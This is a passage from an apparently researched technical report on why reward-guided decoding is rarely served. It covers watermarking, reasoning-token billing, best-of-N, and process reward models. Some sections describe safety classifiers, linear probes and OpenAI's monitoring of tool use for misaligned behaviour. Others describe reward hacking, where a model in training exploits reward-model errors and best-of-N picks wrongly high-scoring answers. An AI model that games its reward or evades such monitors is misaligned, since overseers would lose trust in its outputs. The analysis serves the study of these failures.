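Watermarking is even closer to per-token guidance, because it scores candidate tokens at every step and uses the scores to help choose one. It does this to leave a statistical pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the secret key can detect. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot.

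At each step, SynthID-Text combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random seed. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a different set of scores for each round of a tournament. In a three-round tournament, the system draws eight candidates from the language model's probabilities and pairs them up. The higher-scoring token in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, until one token is left. A detector can later recompute the scores without the language model and check whether the text's tokens score higher than expected by chance.

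One round changes a token's probability from p(v) to

p(v) · (1 + g(v) − G)

where g(v) is the token's score and G is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Over many seeds, g(v) and G both average one half, so the factor averages 1 and the watermark favours no word in the long run. Reward guidance instead multiplies p(v) by a factor that grows with the reward, so it favours the same kinds of text every time. That is its purpose, but it also means that an operator has to check whether the favoured text is really better.

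The watermark adds little time because a simple function produces the scores. When Dathathri and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on four of Google's TPU chips, a 30-round tournament raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. The watermark's computation doesn't grow with the model, so the percentage would be smaller for a larger one.

Google also tested the watermark on live traffic. Across about 20 million Gemini responses, half of them watermarked, thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Dathathri and colleagues then adapted the watermark to speculative decoding, because production systems often use it. One version keeps the full speed but may make the watermark harder to detect. A second version avoids that problem but may be slower.

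A watermark doesn't improve the answer for the user. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic says it will add a version of SynthID-Text to future Claude models to comply with the EU AI Act. It says the effect on speed is negligible, though it gives no timings, and that the price stays the same because the method produces no extra tokens. Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide at launch because it has no lasting way to restrict it by region. Using one setting for everyone suits an engine that batches many users' requests together.

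### Classifiers that can stop an answer

Safety classifiers show that companies will also run a trained scoring model while the user waits. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the answer as it streamed. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the output classifier has a value head, which is a layer that returns a score, and it generates no text. It is very similar in form to a reward model.

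The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can stop an answer, but unlike a reward model that guides decoding, it doesn't select among candidate continuations. It evaluates the answer in batches of tokens as the language model produces them, and the model doesn't need a score before choosing its next token. If the classifier flags the text, the system blocks everything that follows.

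Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version still required 23.7% more compute. An improved classifier that read the answer together with the question was more robust but used 50% more compute than the earlier classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues first reduced this by having a small classifier screen all traffic and send about 10% of it to a larger one, which, together with other optimisations, cut the compute by a factor of 5.4. They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal values that the language model has already computed.

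A probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In a one-month test on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screened every conversation and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second-stage classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the complete system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

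Companies sometimes accept using more compute. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use in the public deployment of its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI acknowledges this takes significant compute. For another of its safety systems, OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide what needs a closer look and sometimes runs the check asynchronously so that users don't have to wait.

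Cunningham and colleagues suggest future work on using classifier scores directly in sampling, which would be a form of reward-guided decoding. Anthropic already runs scoring models on live traffic, so it had the scores but used them only to decide whether to stop an answer.

### Where reward guidance differs

The table compares these additions with two forms of reward guidance. The overheads were measured on different systems, so they show only rough differences in scale.

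| Addition | Cost | When the extra work runs | What the system discards | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | Saves time at low load, can lose it at high load | Small model drafts, then one pass checks all guesses | Rejected guesses | Same text, sooner |
| Grammar mask | Almost none for simple grammars | On the CPU during the model's pass | Nothing | Output that software can read |
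| Watermark | 0.57% more time per token | During sampling | Nothing beyond candidate tokens | Text that the provider can identify |
| Streaming classifier | About 1% more compute | Alongside generation | The rest of a blocked answer | Fewer dangerous answers |
| Per-token guidance | An extra model pass per token | Before sampling, or in parallel on another GPU | Candidate tokens | Higher reward score |
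| Best-of-N | N times as many decoded tokens, plus scoring | After all answers are complete | All answers but one | Higher reward score |

Per-token guidance differs from the other additions most clearly in the delay it adds, although a slow grammar can add just as much. The problem with best-of-N is discarded text rather than delay. Speculative decoding also discards text, but its guesses come from a smaller model and use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. The rejected answers in best-of-N come from the full-size model and take up cache memory until the best answer is chosen.

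**Having one setting for all users** matters less than it first appears. Each request can include its own grammar because the same software turns every grammar into the same kind of mask, though vLLM's developers did remove the option to choose different grammar software for each request. Similarly, an operator could load one reward model and let each request specify its own weight w. Supporting a different reward model for each user would be much harder, because each model has its own parameters to store and run.

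But an operator who wants to apply the same preferences to everyone can train them into the language model instead. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, this worked about as well as FaRMA. So the kind of per-token guidance that best suits a shared engine is also the easiest to replace with training. Training can't replace the speed-up from a draft model or the secret key of a watermark.

The benefits of the accepted additions are also easier to verify. An operator can time speculative decoding, run a parser on constrained output, test whether a detector finds the watermark, and count the attacks a classifier blocks. An increase in a reward model's score is easy to measure too, but it is useful to the operator only if its scores match what users want.

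### Rewarding a small model for good drafts

Reward-guided speculative decoding comes closest to giving a reward model the advantages of the accepted additions. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model to save computation instead of adding more. For each step of a solution, a small draft model writes a candidate, and a process reward model scores it from 0 to 1. The system keeps the candidate if it scores at least 0.7. Otherwise, a large model writes a replacement.

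Reward-guided speculative decoding can keep a good step that ordinary speculative decoding may reject because the large model would have phrased it differently. However, it no longer guarantees that the output follows the large model's probabilities. It also doesn't need a set of competing answers. Each step is final once the system has accepted or rewritten it, so the user could read the solution as it is generated.

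In the main example, the draft and reward models had 7 billion parameters each and the large model had 72 billion. The system solved 88.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 85.6% for the large model alone, and used nearly 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations. The reduction could not have been much larger with models of these sizes, because running both small models on every token takes 28 billion operations per token, about a fifth of the large model's 144 billion. Best-of-N, which used the same reward model to choose among 64 answers from the draft model, reached 86.2%.

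Liao and colleagues report that solutions averaged 18 steps, so the reward model ran about 18 times per problem instead of once per token. In a smaller setup with a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter large model, the draft model solved 48% of the problems alone. The large model could serve other requests in the meantime.

The saving in arithmetic doesn't translate directly into lower cost or delay, because the operator has to keep three models in memory. The code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding (RSD) for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, lists at least three GPUs as a requirement when vLLM runs as an online server, with the explanation that vLLM can't serve several models on one GPU. This limit comes more from the published setup than from the method, since Chen and colleagues ran a generator and a reward model on one consumer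 GPU, using a separate copy of vLLM for each.

Liao and colleagues also tried merging the reward model's weights with the large model's, so that one model could do both jobs. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 66.7%, slightly above the 66.1% with separate models. An operator could therefore avoid hosting a third model, at least for mathematics and science questions. Narasimhan and Menon (2025) pursue similar savings in *Speculative cascades* by combining speculative decoding with cascades, in which a small model handles easy work and leaves the rest to a larger one.

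Outside mathematics and science, the results were much weaker. Liao and colleagues knew of no process reward model for general writing, so they used one trained on complete answers to score each paragraph. They compared the system's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. The system won 18.9% of the comparisons, the draft model alone 7.1% and the large model alone 24.5%. Liao and colleagues had not tuned the threshold and expect a suitable reward model to do better. As tested, though, the system would have saved an operator computation but given users worse answers than the large model alone.

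## How did billing and product design favour reasoning tokens?

Most vendors charge for their models by the token, with one price for the tokens a customer sends (input) and a higher one for the tokens the model writes (output). Reasoning tokens are output, so vendors could charge for them without inventing a new unit. Reward-guided decoding also produces text that the customer never receives and runs a second model, and a vendor would have to decide how to charge for both.

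### Thinking at the price of an answer

OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens. A reply in the forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* works through an example. A customer sends 2,500 input tokens, of which 2,000 are already in OpenAI's prompt cache and cost less. The model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. The bill is about

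500 × input rate + 2,000 × cached-input rate + 3,300 × output rate

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra, one of its flagship models, at $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, 3,300 output tokens cost 16.5 cents, including 15 cents for 3,000 tokens that the customer never sees. The input adds less than a cent.

Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, charging $15 per million output tokens, including thinking tokens. With later models, it showed customers a summary of the thinking but still charged for all the original thinking tokens.

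In April 2025, Google priced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.60 per million output tokens with thinking turned off and $3.50 with it turned on. When Google released the stable version in June, it replaced both prices with a single price of $2.50.

Providers have some cost-based reason to charge more for thinking. In the earlier worked example, reasoning and best-of-8 each decoded 4,000 tokens, but reasoning used eight times as much cache memory, multiplied by the time it was held. If every token had the same price, both would bring in the same revenue. A provider short of memory might therefore earn more from best-of-8, provided enough requests used the reward model to justify hosting it. OpenAI charges more for very long contexts, raising Astra's output price by half, to $75.

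A customer's bill can change even when the price per token doesn't, because the number of tokens can change from one model to the next. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both adjusted prices and usage limits as newer reasoning models consumed far more tokens on long tasks. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that family, by about 80%. After such a cut, a customer whose requests used five times as many tokens would pay about the same as before.

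### A setting customers can understand

Reasoning also gave vendors a simple control to offer, one that customers can set without knowing how the model works. OpenAI's effort setting has seven levels, from "none" to "max", although each model supports only some of them. OpenAI recommends low effort for work such as drafting and customer support, and high effort for complex debugging and planning. It advises customers to use "xhigh" only if their own tests show a benefit that justifies the cost and delay.

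The setting guides how many tokens the model uses but doesn't fix the number. At any level, the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on hard ones. Best-of-N generates N answers even to an easy question, unless the system has a rule for stopping early.

On newer models, customers can change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation without losing the cached prompt, so they can raise it for a difficult step. But they can't always turn reasoning off; GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects requests that set the effort to "none".

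Other vendors offer similar controls. Together AI, which hosts open models, lets users turn reasoning on or off for some models and choose low, medium or high effort for others. According to the blog post *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026), Claude's effort setting changes both how long the model thinks and how fully it answers, whereas OpenAI has a separate setting for the length of the answer.

A thinking budget lets the customer set a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. OpenAI instead lets customers limit total output, including reasoning. With Astra, a limit of 25,000 tokens caps the output cost of one request at $1.25, but the customer still pays if the model reaches the limit before it answers.

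Reward-guided decoding could have had an equally simple control, with "low" meaning one candidate, "medium" four and "high" sixteen. The cost of best-of-N might be easier to predict than that of reasoning, because it is roughly N times the cost of an ordinary answer, while the number of reasoning tokens varies widely.

Besides effort, OpenAI lets customers of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models choose between "standard" and "pro" modes, and pro mode does more work on each request. Customers can evidently handle a setting that doesn't just control the length of a chain of thought.

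### How would a vendor charge for rejected answers?

The best-of-8 example produced eight answers of 500 tokens each, and the reward model read 4,500 tokens. The table shows what a customer might pay under different billing rules at Astra's prices of $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens. It leaves out the half cent for the prompt. The higher rate and the flat fee are hypothetical, set to bring in as much as charging for every decoded token.

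| What the vendor charges for | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|
| The returned answer only | 2.5 cents |
| All eight answers | 20 cents |
| All eight answers, plus the reward model's reading at the input rate | 24.5 cents |
| The returned answer, at eight times the normal rate | 20 cents |
| The returned answer, plus a flat fee of 17.5 cents | 20 cents |
| For comparison: 3,500 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer | 20 cents |

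OpenAI already uses a version of each of these rules. In pro mode, it bills all the tokens the model uses to produce the final answer at the standard rate. The same rule would cover rejected answers without any change. OpenAI has also sold separate pro models at a higher rate, such as GPT-5.5 Pro at six times the output price of GPT-5.5.

Billing for a second model's work has a precedent in training. When one of OpenAI's models grades answers during a customer's training job, OpenAI bills the grading tokens at that model's rate. OpenAI also charges a flat $10 per thousand web searches, plus the cost of the tokens retrieved. Its moderation classifier, a scoring model that checks text for harmful content, is free to use.

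Each rule has drawbacks. A vendor that charges only for the returned answer absorbs the cost of the other seven candidates. A flat fee works only if answers have similar lengths. For a 4,000-token answer, the seven rejected candidates would cost $1.40 at Astra's output rate, eight times the fee in the table. Charging for every token avoids these problems, but the customer then pays for answers the vendor threw away. That charge may be harder to justify than one for reasoning tokens, which contribute to the answer the customer receives.

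These are ordinary pricing decisions, and none of them prevents a vendor from selling reward-guided decoding. Per-token billing made reasoning convenient to introduce because vendors already metered, priced and invoiced tokens. OpenAI also varies its prices by urgency, and Astra's output costs half as much in batch processing and twice as much in fast mode. A vendor could have offered best-of-N at the batch price to customers who don't mind waiting.

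### Whose reward model?

A vendor also needs a reward model whose scores its customers would accept, and customers want different things. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* describes some who want code that passes tests, some who want facts extracted into a fixed format, and some who want complicated rules applied correctly. A reward model trained on general human preferences may not score any of these accurately.

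OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* shows how specific a useful score can be. In its example, a company wants a model to say whether its security policy complies with a requirement and explain why. Half the score depends on whether the verdict exactly matches the correct one. For the other half, GPT-4o grades the explanation from 0 to 1, using the company's policy, a reference answer and several graded examples.

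That score would be useless during a live request because both halves of it compare the model's answer with a known correct one. The company has correct answers for its training questions but not for new questions from users. To guide live answers, it would need a reward model that can judge them without a reference answer, which is harder to build.

A vendor could host a separate reward model for each customer, but each model would need memory and maintenance even if its customer sent few requests. The vendor would also have to retrain per-token reward models such as FaRMA and GenARM for any new language model with a different vocabulary.

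Providers replace commercial models often. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, 16 months later. Even a reward model that works on plain text needs retesting when the language model changes, because the new model may make mistakes that the old one did not.

Customers can run best-of-N with their own reward model. They might request eight answers, pay for all of them, score them on their own computers and keep the best. The vendor doesn't have to provide a reward model or set a new price, and the customer doesn't need access to the serving engine's internals.

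Per-token guidance needs access to the engine's token choices as it makes them, but commercial interfaces normally return text only after the engine has chosen it. Some have returned the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, or let customers raise or lower the chances of particular tokens in advance. Neither feature lets a reward model adjust token choices as the text develops.

A customer could try to get around this by requesting one token at a time. For the 500-token answer in the worked example, that means 500 requests, each containing the prompt and everything written so far, for a total of about 375,000 input tokens. Those tokens would cost $3.75 at Astra's normal input rate, or 37.5 cents if they all qualified for the cached rate, while an ordinary answer costs 2.5 cents. The customer would also have to wait for 500 round trips over the internet.

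When a vendor hides a model's chain of thought, customers can't use a process reward model to score its steps. OpenAI restricts how customers can reuse even its encrypted reasoning, partly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Full access to the logits would also help someone copy a model, which may be one reason vendors don't offer it.

Companies that run open models on their own servers have none of these restrictions. They can attach a reward model through vLLM's logits processors and decide what it should reward. The access problem therefore explains why outside developers couldn't add per-token guidance to closed commercial models, though the vendors could have added it.

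### Using the reward once, in training

Vendors and customers can also use a reward model to train the language model, then serve the trained model without it. Training has a fixed cost, F. Guidance during requests has an extra cost, c, that recurs with every request. Over Q requests, training is cheaper if

F < c · Q

This assumes that training improves the answers as much as guidance would and that the trained model costs no more to run. In the best-of-8 example, the 3,500 rejected tokens would cost 17.5 cents at Astra's list price. At that price, a $1 million training run would pay for itself after about 5.7 million requests. A vendor presumably spends less per token than it charges, so it would need more requests to break even. But a vendor can spread the cost of training over all its customers, while a small company has to recover it from its own traffic.

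**Best-of-N distillation** applies this idea directly. It trains a model so that a single answer is about as good as the best of N. Suppose p(y) is the probability that the original model writes the answer y, and q(y) is the share of the model's answers that score lower than y. If no two answers have the same score and each is individually rare, best-of-N returns y with a probability of about

N · p(y) · q(y)^(N−1)

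When a reward model picks the best of eight candidates, an answer that beats 90% of the language model's answers becomes 3.8 times as likely, while an average one becomes a sixteenth as likely. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed BOND, which trains the language model to match these new probabilities. After training, the model needs to write only one answer, and the reward model is no longer used.

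**Reinforcement fine-tuning** lets customers do something similar with their own reward. OpenAI offered it for its reasoning model o4-mini. The customer uploads prompts and defines a grader, which can be an exact-match test, code, another language model or a combination. For each prompt, the system samples several answers, grades them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The customer then uses the trained model through the ordinary interface.

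OpenAI recommends starting with between several dozen and a few hundred training examples. The task must be one on which experts agree, and the model must already succeed at it sometimes, because training can only reinforce good answers it produces. Best-of-N has the same limit, since a reward model can't choose a right answer if every candidate is wrong.

OpenAI's prices show when this kind of training pays off for a customer. Training o4-mini costs $100 an hour, and the trained version costs $16 per million output tokens instead of $4.40. Suppose training takes ten hours and each answer, including its reasoning, is 2,000 tokens long. Leaving out input and grading, the costs are:

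- **Trained model, one answer:** 3.2 cents per request, after paying $1,000 for training.
- **Original model, best of eight:** 7 cents per request. Training pays for itself after about 26,000 requests.
- **Original model, best of four:** 3.5 cents per request. Training takes more than 300,000 requests to pay for itself.
- **Original model, best of three:** 2.6 cents per request. This is cheaper than the trained model, so training never pays for itself.

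People who argue for training usually assume that the trained model costs no more to run, but OpenAI charges a large premium for running one. A customer who needed only a few candidate answers would have saved money by selecting among them instead of training a model. Customers who agreed to share data with OpenAI paid half the premium rate, so training was more often the cheaper option for them.

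Customers also have to recover the cost of training a model before it is shut down. OpenAI scheduled both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026, about 18 months after o4-mini's release. It had already closed its fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and it says existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. At OpenAI, at least, customer-specific rewards have therefore struggled to last as a self-service product, even when used only in training.

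TAO (Test-time Adaptive Optimization), which Databricks announced in March 2025, needs only examples of the prompts a customer's model receives, not correct answers. The system generates several answers to each prompt, scores them (for instance, with a reward model Databricks built), and uses the scores to train the model through reinforcement learning. It compares candidate answers only during training, so the trained model costs as much to run as the original.

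These methods still need a reward model, but they use it during training rather than while serving a request. Customers mainly lose flexibility, because changing what the reward favours requires another round of training. That matters little to a vendor with one general set of preferences and millions of requests, but more to a company with few requests or rules that change every week.

### Tokens the customer can't count

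Reasoning tokens are easy to bill but hard for a customer to check. A customer can count the tokens in an ordinary answer by running it through a tokenizer, but can't do this with hidden reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the o1 series, in September 2024, Langfuse (2024), which makes software for tracking model costs, warned that it could not calculate the cost of using them from the visible text and needed the token counts that OpenAI reported.

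Those counts can confuse customers. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a developer asks why a four-token "Hello, world!" is counted as 214 output tokens. Of these, 192 are recorded as reasoning tokens and four are the visible text. The other 18 may be the hidden formatting tokens that OpenAI's guide mentions.

A developer using Gemini 2.5 Pro through an OpenAI-compatible interface had to infer the number of thinking tokens by subtraction. The usage record in *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility* lists 758 prompt tokens, 102 output tokens and a total of 1,725, so the remaining 865 were presumably thinking tokens.

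A more serious complaint appeared on OpenAI's forum in July 2026. In *Gpt-5.6*, the operator of ChessBench, a site where language models play chess against each other, reports being charged for 466,818 output tokens on a single move. The visible answer was four characters long, and OpenAI's record listed only 21,064 reasoning tokens. Over two days, the operator paid about $320 for GPT-5.6 output that he estimates should have cost about $36.

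Users in the thread worked out a likely cause. GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning in blocks of about 512 tokens, and the billing system seemed to add the running total again after every block. With R reasoning tokens in k equal blocks, the number billed for a completed answer would be

visible tokens + R + R · (k + 1) / 2

One user tested this on a request with 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven blocks and a four-character answer. If the answer counts as four tokens, the formula gives 18,124, which is exactly the number OpenAI reported.

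Another customer's complaint, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, fits the same pattern. It reports a $250 charge for 16 million output tokens on one query, although the reasoning had stopped at its limit of 128,000 tokens. That much reasoning would fill 250 blocks of 512 tokens, and adding together the running totals after each block would give 16.1 million. OpenAI staff asked for details of the ChessBench requests and escalated the case, but by early August the thread contained no confirmation of the fault.

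The ChessBench operator could detect the problem because OpenAI reported reasoning tokens separately and that count seemed to be right. He also timed the requests. The billed total implied that the model wrote about 2,000 tokens per second in the worst case, while the reasoning count implied a plausible 60 to 92 across all his requests. If both numbers had been wrong by a smaller amount, a customer might never have noticed.

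Charging for rejected candidates would create the same problem if the vendor kept those candidates hidden. The vendor could let customers inspect them and count the tokens, but that would give competitors more text for distillation.

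## Was the obstacle serving cost or answer quality?

Vendors could have served best-of-N and found a way to bill for it. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how much a reward model improves the answers.

Three explanations could account for why serving systems mostly didn't offer decoding guided by a reward model, and each leads to a different prediction. If serving cost was the obstacle, reward models should clearly improve answers when a laboratory pays for the computation, and the gains should appear in benchmark results but not in products. If answer quality was the obstacle, the gains should be small at any budget, or should mostly disappear when compared with a simpler method, such as a majority vote. If customers had little demand because training had already provided the benefit, a reward model should help lightly trained models a lot and well-trained ones much less.

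### Two laboratories with both methods

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the o1 series, the company's first reasoning models, and reported o1's scores on the 2024 AIME exams. With one answer per problem, o1 solved an average of 11.1 out of 15 problems, or 74%. With a majority vote among 64 answers per problem, it solved 12.5, or 83%. With the top answer from 1,000 ranked by a learned scoring function, it solved 13.9, or 93%.

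Going from one answer to 64 raised the score by 1.4 problems per exam, and going from 64 to 1,000 raised it by another 1.4. The second gain has two possible causes, because OpenAI also switched from voting to reranking with a scorer. It doesn't report a vote among 1,000 answers or a reranking of 64, so the scorer's own contribution is unknown.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' rules. For each problem, the system wrote many programs and chose 50 to submit, using public test cases, tests that the model had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while random choices would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model had therefore written many good programs that the selection missed. Here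 too, OpenAI doesn't separate the learned scorer's effect from that of the tests.

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), published with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a clearer comparison. It reports 84.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using a learned scoring model and as much computation as 256 separate answers. Its chart plots results for the scoring model and for majority voting against the number of samples, and Anthropic says the scorer kept improving results at sample counts where voting no longer helped. A third line shows how often at least one answer was correct. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) points out that no system achieved this third result, because the correct answer still has to be picked out from the others.

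Anthropic said this kind of parallel scaling was not available in the deployed model, though it was continuing the research. It gave no reason for leaving it out, but the price of the samples is a plausible one. Anthropic allowed up to 64,000 thinking tokens, which cost 96 cents at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output price of $15 per million tokens. If each of 256 samples used the full budget, one question would cost about $246. The actual cost would be lower, since Anthropic found that Claude generally stopped before reaching its limit on AIME problems.

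Both companies thus had a scorer that worked well enough to publish, and both released the reasoning without the scorer. This fits the cost explanation, at least for hundreds of samples. It is little evidence that cost was the obstacle for four or eight samples, which a product could more easily afford.

### What a scorer adds to a vote

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the effect of a scorer on a reasoning model with 32 samples. The reasoning model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer to rank correct solutions to maths problems above incorrect ones. The scorer read only the final solution, not the thinking before it.

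They compared best-of-N with a majority vote and with a weighted vote, which chooses the answer a with the highest

Σ r(x, yᵢ), summed over all solutions yᵢ that end in a

Suppose three solutions end in 42, with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and two end in 17, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Best-of-N returns 17 because the highest-scoring solution, at 0.9, ends in 17. The weighted vote returns 42 because the scores for 42 add up to 1.2, while those for 17 add up to 1.1.

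| Accuracy with 32 samples | One answer | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

Best-of-32 did worse than a plain vote on all three maths sets, because one wrong answer with a high score can be selected. The weighted vote did better than both. On AIME 2025, it scored 16.9 points higher than a single answer, but the plain vote scored 14.7 points higher without a reward model. Across other sample counts and another way of combining scores with votes, the largest gain over a plain vote on AIME 2025 was 5.1%.

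Scoring also took little compute. Generating 32 solutions took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations on average, and scoring them took 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2% as much. A generative verifier that wrote out a critique of each solution needed 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than generating the solutions did. In best-of-N with an ordinary scoring model, nearly all the compute therefore goes to generating the samples. An operator who has already generated 32 samples can score them for a small improvement with little extra compute, but a faster reward model does little for an operator who wants to avoid generating that many.

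*MedPRMBench* (2026) used a process reward model to score answers from three 8-billion-parameter models, with 64 answers to each medical exam question. Weighting the vote among those answers by their scores gave a similarly modest benefit, which varied with the model.

*OPV* (2025) reports a much larger total gain. Its verifier, which checks a summary of the chain of thought, raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.2% to 73.3% as the computing budget grew. This 18.1-point gain is measured from the starting accuracy, so it may include improvement that voting alone would have produced. In the test by Montgomery and colleagues, voting accounted for most of a gain of similar size.

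With only a few samples, selection tends to add less. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) had two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, choose among their own answers on eight benchmarks, with five candidates for each coding problem and three for each reasoning problem. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 points over a single answer, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 5. A trained reward model might have chosen better, but it could not have selected a correct answer when every candidate was wrong.

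Tomihari and Ichikawa therefore used the model's criticism of its answers to write new candidates. This method beat selection alone in 9 of 16 tests and solved some coding problems on which all the original candidates had failed. A reasoning model can make similar corrections within a single chain of thought, by criticizing one line and then changing what it writes next.

Majority voting works only for answers that software can compare, so an operator choosing between two essays needs a reward model or another judge. Reward models are most needed where their choices are hard to check.

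### Why scoring each step disappointed

DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search before settling on long reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports three problems with process reward models. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too slow to collect in bulk. Third, a language model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

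In the tree search experiment, the language model marked its reasoning steps, and a value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, guided the search. Both models were then trained on the results, and the process was repeated. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position does, so the experiment limited how far each branch could expand, and the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also too hard to train for the cycle to keep producing improvements.

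These negative results concern training. DeepSeek's researchers say that a process reward model is good at reranking answers and can help guide a search, but that the benefit was too small for the computation it added to large-scale reinforcement learning. They also say that tree search can improve answers at inference time with a value model trained in advance, and that their failures don't prove that either approach can't produce a good reasoning model. The results explain why DeepSeek trained R1 as it did, but they are weak evidence against using a reward model while a user waits.

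*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several searches guided by a reward model with best-of-8, in which the reward model picks one of eight complete answers. Across 23 sets of maths problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the best beam search 71.9%, Monte Carlo tree search 71.2% and a majority vote 71.4%. The differences between best-of-8 and the two searches were not statistically significant, although the searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight ordinary samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the reward model did not always pick a right answer when there was one.

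Cinquin and colleagues trace the problem to the scores for early steps. The correlation between the reward model's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps before the end. A step-by-step search therefore uses the least reliable scores to decide which solutions to abandon, a problem that best-of-N avoids. The reward model was also less reliable on kinds of problems it had not seen in training. The study used only one language model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, with its matching reward model.

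In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) show mathematically that the deeper a search goes, the more likely some hopeless partial solution is to get a high score by accident. For example, if each wrong step had a 1% chance of an undeserved top score, a search that scored 160 wrong steps would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%, chance of encountering at least one.

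Their remedy accounts for how wrong the scores might be and keeps promising alternatives in the search when the scores are too noisy to trust. It needs no retraining, and it improved on ordinary guided search by 17% to 35% on average. Some of the weakness that Cinquin and colleagues found may therefore lie in how searches use the scores, which developers can fix.

### When more candidates make answers worse

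Best-of-N can fail in a related way, known as reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. A reward model is usually accurate on typical answers, but the more candidates it ranks, the more likely it is that one is an unusual answer whose score is far too high. Best-of-N then picks that answer.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) showed this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. GSM8K accuracy also rose and then fell with two newer reward models of similar size.

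Their solution is to penalise unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and its prediction error e(x, y) is large when an answer is unlike them. The system then ranks candidates by

r(x, y) − λ · e(x, y)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined score reached only 11.0% at 512, while ranking by the penalty alone reached 22.1%. On those tasks, the system did better when it ignored the reward model's score and used only the penalty.

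Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical point, and that a more cautious selection rule can avoid the decline. They also show that no selection rule can fully make up for an inaccurate reward model. In the worst case, the chosen answer falls short of the best achievable quality by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

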